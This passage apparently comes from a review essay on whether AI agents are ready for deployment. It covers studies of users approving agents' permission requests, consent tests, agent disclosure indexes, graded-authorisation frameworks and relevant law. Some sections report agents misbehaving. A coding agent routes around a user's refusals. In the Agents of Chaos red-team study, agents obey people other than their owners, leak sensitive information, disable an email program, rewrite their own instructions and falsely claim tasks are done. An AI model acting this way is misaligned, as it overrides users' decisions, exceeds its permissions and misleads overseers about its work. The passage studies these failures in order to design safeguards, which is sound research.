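Of the 293 parents, 70 (24%) passed on the first attempt, but 85% said in the exit survey that they understood the privacy terms. A deployer will therefore learn very little about users' actual understanding by asking whether they feel informed.

In three of the designs, parents could consent whatever their quiz score. Of the 110 in those designs who failed the quiz, 97.3% consented, as did 96.9% of the 32 who passed. Clicking to consent was therefore no evidence that a parent understood the policy. The result does not show that those who failed would have refused if they had understood, because the terms were fairly ordinary and gave an informed parent little reason to refuse. To find out whether understanding affects consent, an experimenter would need to include terms that an informed person ought to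 reject.

In the other three designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and try again, and only those who passed could consent. Two thirds of the 113 parents who retook the quiz improved, but the questions were the same, so some may have remembered them. Only 29 passed. After both attempts, 84 of the 151 parents in these designs had not passed, so a real app with this rule would have turned away more than half of its willing users.

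The slides produced the best first scores, but parents who viewed them saw the key terms twice. No design had a statistically significant advantage over plain text after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The decision was hypothetical, and 914 of the 1,207 people who started the study did not finish it. Most of them left near the beginning, but if some left because the process annoyed them, the burden figures are too low.

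Only 32% of parents knew that disputes would go to binding arbitration instead of a court, and a parent could get that question wrong and still reach the pass mark. A deployer should avoid this weakness, because the arbitration term may matter most if something goes wrong.

### How do people answer an agent's requests?

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, the developer of Claude Code, that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone can't show whether users approve out of habit. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 70 has the same 93% approval rate as one who refuses 70 at random, but the second user approves about 65 of the bad requests. Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused.

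Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

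In the survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These are self-reports from volunteers recruited through contacts and social media, and they probably overstate how careful the respondents are.

Refusing a request may not prevent what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. An employee who refuses to let an agent send an invoice to an online register would presumably also object to it pasting the same text into a search engine, but a "deny" button may block only the first attempt.

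In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed participants' decisions instead of asking about them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

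One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred the other ten to the participant. Each person in a third group set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
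|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of people using automatic review. The second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

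The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most of the unrequested actions were therefore sent back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of these. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Automatic review failed in a similar way. The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 seconds in the group that judged every action, but they blocked no more of the unrequested actions than that group did.

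An approval is not necessarily a mistake, since some people may have been happy to buy the lounge pass. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked for the call. Stronger evidence of poor decisions comes from comparing participants' approvals with what they had said beforehand. In 56 cases, participants were asked to approve an action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

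The experiment has some weaknesses. Yan kept recruiting for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was at least as large among the first 94 participants. No real money or data was at stake. All the groups felt equally in control, even the one that blocked the least, which is another reason not to rely on how users feel.

### Can standing permissions be narrower?

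One problem with Yan's rules may have been that they were too broad. "Never spend money", for example, also stops purchases the user wants. In the three categories that mixed wanted and unwanted actions, participants wrote only six "never" rules, and these blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. But breadth can't explain everything, because 23 of 35 people still chose "ask" for private information, where every request went beyond the tasks and "never" would not have blocked any action the tasks required.

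*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower permissions with a program called ConLeash. Ordinary software offers to "always allow" a tool, whatever the agent later does with it. ConLeash offers to always allow a limited use, such as searching one folder or emailing certain files to certain people, and asks the user again when the agent goes beyond that. For the purchasing agent, an employee could permit payments up to $1,000 to one supplier's listed account without allowing any other use of the payment tool.

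Sixteen people tried both kinds of permission request on tasks in which the agent sometimes went too far. They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions when that permission was limited and for 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, which uses the limited kind, and one had no preference. ConLeash also allowed 41.9% of actions without asking, because they fell within a limit the person had already set.

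These results measure which options people chose and liked, but not whether they refused the agent's dangerous requests. The study had only 16 participants, and a researcher watched each of them over a video call, which may have changed their behaviour. Before the study, 13 said they used "always allow" simply to make requests go away, but they seldom did so under observation.

The researchers described four situations in which an agent misused an unlimited "always allow" permission, and in each case most participants said they had not expected it. They had been clicking "always allow" at work or at home without knowing what it permitted. Although this is one of the smaller findings, it is especially useful for designing a consent test.

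A limit also has to work as the user understood it. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48 restrictions that participants wrote in their own words, but it could not interpret vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Yan built a separate program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. An employee who writes "never" will reasonably expect no exceptions, so the consent screen should not offer that word unless ordinary software enforces it.

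Another way to reduce permission requests is to predict the answers. Wu and colleagues showed 205 people hypothetical requests for their data and trained a model on their choices. The model predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy. People were more willing to let an assistant always share their data for entertainment (55.6% of requests) than for finance (22.2%), so a single setting for all data would suit few of them.

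However, accurately predicting what a user would click does not always lead to a good decision. 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, even though the study had warned them that the assistant might ask for too much. They shared such data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it did not. A model trained on these choices would learn to overshare too. It would also treat clicks made out of fatigue as preferences, a danger that Salerno and colleagues warn about.

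The same result suggests that the wording of a request can lead users to share more than necessary. If the purchasing agent tells an employee that the lookup skill "needs the full invoice", the employee will probably agree to share it, even though the skill needs only the supplier's name.

### More requests or fewer?

Asking users about every action gives them the most control in principle, and it also gave the best protection in Yan's experiment. The objection is that people stop reading the requests. Both can be true because Yan's participants made 18 decisions in about eleven minutes, which is too short for a habit to form. An employee who handles 500 invoices a month would face at least 18 requests on an ordinary day. Salerno's survey suggests that attention falls with repetition, but no known experiment has followed users of agents for months to check whether they still refuse bad requests.

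When users get fewer permission requests, someone or something else decides which actions are routine. The reviewing model in Yan's study made no serious mistakes, but it judged only seven fairly obvious cases. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers and identified 291 actions that exceeded what the developer had previously permitted. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a model judges each action, stopped six of them, while ConLeash caught 278.

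That comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers identified the 291 cases using the same definition of a limit that the program enforces. Many of the cases may have been harmless, and the automatic mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. But one of the actions it let through deleted a folder in a project other than the one the developer was working on. Switching on automatic review in effect grants a very broad standing permission, and a consent procedure should tell users so.

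On this evidence, the purchasing agent should ask for permission rarely, and only when an employee might reasonably refuse. Narrow standing permissions can cover ordinary payments to accounts on the approved list, but the company's ban on changing that list still applies whatever an employee permits. In each remaining request, the agent should point out what is unusual, such as an amount three times the supplier's previous highest.

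### A consent test for the purchasing agent

The test below, whose details are invented, checks the consent procedure, so a failure indicates a fault in the consent screen, not in the employee. Forty-six people who process invoices and did not help build the agent use it in a two-week pilot. Few companies have that many such employees, but the platform operator can run the test across several customers that use the same screens.

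The participants first go through the consent procedure at a normal pace, with invoices waiting. Nobody tells them in advance that the screen is the subject of the test, though the tester explains this afterwards. They then answer three questions about consequences:

- You upload a $3,000 invoice from a listed supplier and go to lunch. What might the agent have done by the time you return? (Paid it.)
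- You cancel the agent's permission to pay at noon. What happens to a payment it made at 11:50? (Cancelling does not recall it.)
- The invoice names a clerk at the supplier. What happens to her details? (The agent may keep them in memory.)

During the pilot, the tester plants three requests that an informed employee should refuse, such as one to pay the same invoice twice, and sets the payment tool to discard any that someone approves. Another 20 people see altered terms that let the agent pay any account up to $50,000 without asking.

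| What the tester checks | Pass mark, set before the pilot |
|---|---|
| Understanding | At least 45 of the 46 answer each question correctly |
| Refusing bad terms | At most one of the 20 accepts the altered terms |
| Refusing bad requests | At least 45 of the 46 refuse each planted request |
| Approving good requests | People approve at least 95% of the ordinary ones |
| Withdrawing | At least 45 of the 46 cancel the permission within two minutes without help, and the agent then asks before its next payment |

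If 45 of 46 people succeed, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar employees would. Scoring each question separately shows when nobody knows a particular fact, which a good average could hide. Without the mark for ordinary requests, a person who refused everything would look perfectly careful.

A user who accepts the altered terms may not have read them, or may have read them and felt unable to refuse an employer. The tester should ask which it was. Clearer wording would help in the first case, but users in the second need another way to do the job.

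Judging by Yan's results, many designs would fail on the planted requests. If a design fails, the company should stop relying on the employee for those decisions and have the payment tool block duplicate invoices itself. It should repeat the test after any change that alters a correct answer, such as a new skill that sends more data outside the company.

Someone other than the deployer should write the quiz questions. Users' share of responsibility depends partly on what they could foresee, so a deployer could shift blame onto its own staff by making the quiz too easy.

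### What does data protection law add?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it, and must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful. The GDPR concerns personal data, so it does not determine whether an employee has properly authorised the agent to spend money.

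The Regulation also sets a lower standard of proof than the readiness condition. As Ma and colleagues read it, it mainly requires organisations to inform people and to prove that they consented, without verifying that they understood particular terms. A company could therefore keep good legal records of consent and still fail the readiness condition. Ma and colleagues favour a stricter standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which whoever seeks consent must be able to show that the person understood the important terms.

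Consent would probably be the wrong legal basis for the purchasing agent. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because refusing may have consequences. The company would more likely rely on another basis in the Regulation, such as its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. An "I agree" button would then add little legally, though the employee would still need to understand the agent to use it safely.

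The law also protects people who never see the consent button. An organisation that obtains personal data from somebody else must generally tell the person concerned why it is using the data, normally within a month. There are exceptions, such as when this would take disproportionate effort. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, the supplier's clerk may also object to the use of her details, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. To honour her objection, the company must be able to find her details in the agent's memory and remove them.

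The Regulation does not apply to a person who uses an agent at home for purely personal purposes, even if the agent reads messages from dozens of friends. This exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent.

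## Do agents in use meet the conditions, and should every agent have to?

No agent in use is publicly known to meet all five readiness conditions. However, nobody has checked for them directly, and most of what outsiders know about deployed agents comes from documents that developers chose to publish.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed such documents for 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent but did not test how the agents behaved. It covers information collected up to the end of 2025, and some developers have probably disclosed more since.

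### What developers have disclosed

Eight of the 45 items concern safety and evaluation, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these (56%). They marked such entries "None found" and used "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent, so a "None found" entry is not evidence that a developer skipped a test. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

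*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, privacy, performance and resilience.

The table separates evidence that something is not done from mere silence. Its counts are out of the 30 agents.

| Condition | What developers disclosed | Evidence that it is not done | Not disclosed or not studied |
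|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency map | 10 agents show detailed traces of their actions | Hu and colleagues say that developers combine components without documenting causal dependencies | Whether any developer keeps a causal map privately |
| Verified combinations | 4 have a safety report on the agent itself, and 3 have documented outside testing | Few tests in open-source projects cover security or resilience | 25 disclose no internal safety results, and 23 have no information on outside testing |
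| Written responsibilities | 15 refer to a general AI safety framework | Some platforms leave guardrails to the customer | What private contracts contain, and whether any set weights |
| Rehearsed incident plan | 20 document a way to pause or stop the agent | 2 browser agents give users no easy way to intervene during a run | Whether anybody has rehearsed, and whether 4 other agents can be stopped at all |
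| Tested consent | Some agents ask before risky steps such as payments | None known | Whether users understand what they accept |

The third column is short because it is hard to confirm from outside that something is absent. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its product for building business agents, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Customers therefore know that the product was tested, but not whether the test covered anything they care about.

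A safety report on the agent itself is more useful than one on its language model, because the model's report does not cover tools, memory or permissions. The four agents with such a report are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Staufer and colleagues count only two in a case study, so the number depends on what qualifies. Even these reports cannot establish that the second condition is met, because the developer tests the agent it ships and a customer may add skills after release. If others choose the final components, the developer cannot complete the readiness test alone.

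Safety entries were empty most often for business platforms (66%), compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Operators of business platforms may tell paying customers more than they publish, so the company with the purchasing agent should ask the platform operator for its test results before concluding that there are none.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers described their agents' abilities in detail but gave little information about safety. The later survey used different criteria for choosing agents, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure has improved.

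### Two weeks with live agents

Documents also show little about what happens when strangers can talk to an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this with six agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of a command line.

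For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The eleven resulting case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used resources without limit and passed unsafe practices to each other. One agent was trying to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting an email. It disabled its whole email program instead, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

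The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures but didn't measure how often they occur. They also gave the agents more freedom than most companies would, but the agents were less independent than this setup suggests, because scheduled tasks often failed to start and people had to step in.

Two of the results matter for readiness even if such failures are rare. The agents could rewrite their own operating instructions, so a dependency map might be wrong a day after it is drawn. The map would also have to include everyone who can send the agent a message, not just its owner and suppliers. Agents also sometimes report success falsely, so an observer in an incident exercise should check the bank account instead of asking the agent whether it has stopped making payments.

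### Permission by degrees

Hu and colleagues offer only two outcomes, ready or not ready. Several other proposals from 2026 let an organisation give an agent some authority now and more later. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) and *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) both use levels from 0 to 4.

| Level | CAGE-1 | AI-GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs only in an isolated test environment | Finds and summarises information |
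| 1 | Finds and summarises approved information | Recommends, while a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Prepares actions for a person to approve | Acts, with a person approving each consequential action |
| 3 | Takes limited actions alone, within enforced limits | Takes a defined class of actions alone |
| 4 | Runs approved workflows, with continuous monitoring and replayable evidence | Coordinates broader tasks under supervision |

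The purchasing agent would be at level 3 on either scale if it could pay listed accounts up to $5,000 without asking. At level 4, however, CAGE-1 requires stronger proof of control, whereas AI-GRACE only describes greater authority. Buyers should ask a supplier that advertises a "level 4 agent" which scale it means.

On CAGE-1's second scale, an assessor scores the agent from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and replayable) on twelve dimensions, including authority, memory, tool safety and behaviour after a failure. An agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension before it enters production, so good task performance cannot make up for weak control of payments.

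In one of Sure's examples, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but company policy requires a second approval for payments above $50,000. The agent prepares the payment, but the system marks it as having no effect, refers it to an approver and stores a record of the decision. An assessor then adds the approval and replays the request to check that the payment now goes through.

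This is a good test of a rule the company already has. It would have missed the $4,000 invoice fraud, which was below any such threshold, unless someone had also written a rule about new bank accounts.

In AI-GRACE, the level is just a label for a more detailed document, the "Agent Operating Envelope". The envelope lists what the agent may and may not do, with which accounts, data, tools and outside parties, for how long, and when it must stop or ask. Deployment requires three things, none of which can replace another: evidence that the technical controls work; permission under law, contract and company policy; and a named person who accepts the remaining risk.

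Cuneo and colleagues apply this to a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain customers' bills and help pay them. They rate each capability the bank needs as sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The bank's existing payment service is sufficient, but its connection to the new assistant is not yet demonstrated. The bank therefore authorises engineers to build and test the assistant, but not to release it. After release, customers would approve each payment, and the bank would reject any payment whose payee had changed after approval.

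The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorisation profile for each use of an agent, so the same agent could have one profile for paying invoices and another for answering suppliers' questions. The profile has seven sections:

- identity and scope
- operating context
- authority, including actions that need a checkpoint
- controls
- test evidence and the thresholds for granting more authority
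- monitoring, incidents and changes
- sign-offs and dates for renewal

An organisation completes the profile in three phases (design, deployment and monitoring) and must meet set requirements before moving to the next phase.

The profile usefully limits an agent called by another agent to actions that both are permitted to take. If a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit calls a payment agent with a $20,000 limit, the limit for that task is $5,000. The World Economic Forum also warns that a system can break policy even if all its parts are fully certified.

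Huo and colleagues provide a checklist instead of levels. Before deployment, an organisation should have a system for recording runs, a list of likely failures, acceptance criteria, a full test in a realistic environment, and procedures for human oversight and for undoing changes. Later questions cover early monitoring and long-term improvement.

When a run fails, they suggest trying to recover it, for instance by having the agent reflect and retry, before reversing the changes or calling a person. This would be dangerous for the purchasing agent, because if a payment went through but the confirmation was lost, a retry could pay the supplier twice. Cuneo and colleagues handle this better by holding any payment with an unclear status until someone has compared the records.

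The checklist also recommends letting agents turn past runs into new skills. Each new skill changes the agent after the organisation has tested it, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who should audit these changes.

In 2026, an international group of researchers, companies and officials set out a looser principle called "validated deployment". Under this principle, organisations should match their tests and release criteria to an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. They should also keep reassessing the agent after release and withdraw it if necessary.

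None of these proposals includes all five conditions in full.

| Proposal | Dependencies | Combinations | Responsibilities | Rehearsal | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-1 | Lists tools and data sources | Tests conflicts between memory, policy and sources | Owners and approval limits | Incident handling | Not covered |
| AI-GRACE | Maps services and dependencies | Tests the assembled agent | Owners, limits and supplier checks | Recovery tests | Approval of payments, but no test of understanding |
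| Authorisation profile | Lists components, tools and memory | Authorises linked agents as one system | Named owners and sign-offs | Incident records and practice cases for supervisors | Not a section of the profile |
| August checklist | Records runs | Tests complete workflows | Which decisions a person reviews | Procedures for undoing changes | Not covered |
| Validated deployment | Not covered | Tests in realistic conditions | Separate tasks for developers, deployers and evaluators | Not covered | Not covered |

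Consent is the condition they neglect most. Several rely on people to approve actions, but none requires a test of whether those people understand what they are approving.

Their evidence is no better than that for the readiness condition. Sure's examples, including the scores that rise from 1 or 2 to 4 once the controls are in place, are illustrations, and Sure only suggests a trial on three to five agents. Cuneo and colleagues state that AI-GRACE has not been empirically validated. The authorisation profile draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, which can show that practitioners recognise a problem but not that a form solves it. Huo and colleagues base their checklist on research into testing and debugging, but don't compare organisations that use it with those that don't.

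### The case for requiring all five

The main argument for a single test is that the conditions depend on each other, so an organisation that skips one may do another badly without noticing.

Graded schemes are especially prone to this problem because the company must judge how risky an agent is before it knows how much evidence to require. Suppose the company considers an agent that sorts office photographs to be low-risk and doesn't require a dependency map for it. The agent uses the same login as the purchasing agent, so anybody who takes control of it can reach the bank account. The company needed the map to discover the shared login and see that the agent was not low-risk. The World Economic Forum similarly asks for a description of the system's architecture before the final risk classification, since the same agent can be harmless or dangerous depending on its tools and memory.

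Most of the links between the conditions run in one direction. A consent test depends on verification, which works without one. An exercise may reveal an error in the dependency map, but a company can draw the map without holding an exercise. The argument for requiring a map of every agent is therefore very strong, and the argument for requiring an exercise or a consent test is much weaker.

### The case against

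Hardly any large agent could pass the second condition as worded, because twenty components already form more than a million combinations. A regulator that enforced it literally would ban most useful agents. If the regulator instead accepted a few thousand well-chosen test runs, it would be using a graded standard without having said how much evidence is enough. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough.

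Another objection is cost, which is a greater burden for small firms. As an invented example, suppose meeting the conditions takes 300 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $30,000. A company that processes 500 invoices a month would pay $5 per invoice in the first year, while a small firm that processes 20 a month would pay $125. The small firm would go back to paying invoices by hand or buy a finished product from a large supplier.

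Developers' safety disclosures are consistent with this worry. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft published the most thorough safety information. They may do so because they can afford the work, but large companies also face more scrutiny and have more reason to publish.

Sharing test results could reduce the cost. The platform operator could test a standard set of components once, and every customer who kept to that set could rely on the results. AI-GRACE allows this kind of reuse where the original test conditions still hold, but each organisation must still decide what the agent may do. This would help small firms but also give them a reason to stay with the operator's set, which is another advantage for large platforms.

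The author of an invoice-reading skill on an open marketplace cannot test it with every other skill there, and does not know which ones a customer will install. This is a good reason not to impose the whole condition on skill authors, but it does not excuse the deployer, who has the list of installed skills. Authors can still disclose their skill's limits.

The hardest case is a person at home who installs a new skill every few days. That person is the deployer but will not draw a causal graph or run an exercise. Only the platform can help, by checking combinations of skills at installation and blocking the most dangerous actions.

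For agents that employees build for themselves, the World Economic Forum suggests leaving small experiments alone until an agent connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with significant consequences. The agent then needs an authorisation profile. This threshold seems sensible, provided someone notices when an agent crosses it.

As Sure points out, a low-risk agent that summarises public answers to common questions does not need the same evidence as one that can issue refunds. Testing both equally would waste effort that could go into testing the refund agent.

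Grading also has a weakness, because the lower levels depend heavily on human approval. Sure advises most companies to start with levels 1 and 2 and reserves formal evaluation for high-risk agents at levels 3 and 4. But in Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. A level 2 purchasing agent whose employees approve each payment out of habit could be more dangerous than a level 3 agent that can pay only accounts on a list. The World Economic Forum recognises that reviewers get tired and recommends rotating them and testing them on cases with known answers. An organisation should do both before it counts human approval as a safeguard.

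It would be better to ask all five questions about every agent but let the required evidence depend on what the agent can do. For a photo-sorting agent that works on copies in one folder, with no network access, the dependency map might take five minutes, and the rehearsal could be deleting the copies and restoring them once. An agent that can spend money or send out private files should meet a much higher standard, including a live test of the stop mechanism. This keeps the main benefit of the readiness condition, which is that nobody can ignore a question, without requiring the same amount of work for every agent.

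### Is trust the real obstacle?

Hu and colleagues anticipate the objection about cost. They reply that agents are being held back because organisations and the public do not trust them enough to give them authority. They argue that better records would create that trust, so the extra work would speed up adoption in the end.

As part of their evidence, they cite research on self-driving cars as showing that public trust limits adoption more than technical ability does, and that cities which prioritise safety and transparency deploy the cars faster. Even if this is right, the cities may differ in many other ways that could explain the faster deployment, such as their weather, streets and politics.

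The analogy is also loose. A self-driving car shares the road with people who never chose to use it, and a city that distrusts it can ban it. A purchasing agent works inside a company's accounts department. The company needs to trust it, but the public has no say in its use and will probably never know it exists. The comparison works better for agents that deal with the public, such as one that answers patients' questions for a hospital.

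The rest of Hu and colleagues' evidence comes from surveys of what managers say about their companies. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents say their organisations are scaling up agents, and another 39% say theirs are experimenting with them. In a PwC survey, 79% of senior executives say their companies are already adopting agents. Deloitte says agents are spreading faster than the safeguards around them.

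These figures fit poorly with the trust argument. If a lack of good records were stopping companies from adopting agents, fewer companies would be adopting them without such records. Hu and colleagues describe adoption both as a bottleneck and as "already at scale".

The two descriptions can both be true if companies use many agents but, for lack of trust, give each one little authority. This is plausible, and it is close to what Hu and colleagues say elsewhere about companies' reluctance to delegate. But the survey figures they cite don't separate distrust from other reasons for holding back, such as poor results, high running costs or difficulty connecting an agent to old software.

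None of this evidence measures whether a dependency map or a rehearsed incident plan makes anyone more willing to rely on an agent. A supplier could test this by offering the same agent to similar companies and giving a randomly chosen half of them a full readiness record. After six months, it could compare the spending limits set by the two groups.

Even a clear result in favour of the records would not fully answer the objection. A small firm may trust an agent more because of its readiness record and still be unable to afford a record for its own agent. Cost could be the main obstacle for a bakery, even if a bank is held back mostly by a lack of trust.

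### Does any law require testing or an outside audit?

In December 2026, the company could probably deploy its purchasing agent without breaking any AI law, even if nobody had tested or audited the agent. The laws that require testing mostly apply to particular uses, the largest models or regulated industries.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside auditor. These duties are delayed until December 2027.

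The Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. In the purchasing agent, this requirement would cover one of the six components. California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an outside evaluation.

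Work on standards specifically for agents has only begun in the United States, where NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues report that its priorities are agents' identity, authorisation and security. Standards on these subjects would help a company document what its agent is allowed to do and prove which agent took an action. They would help less with the conditions on rehearsal and consent. NIST's standards are also generally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

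Older laws for particular industries can require more than the new AI laws. In AI-GRACE's banking example, the bank's European branch must comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on the reliability of financial companies' computer systems. Cuneo and colleagues read it as requiring the bank to map its dependencies, test continuity and recovery, and assess its suppliers and their contracts. These duties overlap with three of the five readiness conditions. They apply to the bank's systems whether or not a language model is involved, but they would not apply to a manufacturer using the same agent to pay the same invoices.

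Customers can also ask for an outside audit when no law requires one, and many suppliers of business software already have certificates. Most of the 30 agents in the Index have a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, under which an independent auditor reports on a service company's controls. These reports typically cover controls such as who can access customer data and how the company handles software changes. The platform operator could pass such an audit every year even if its payment tool sent money to any account number the model supplied.
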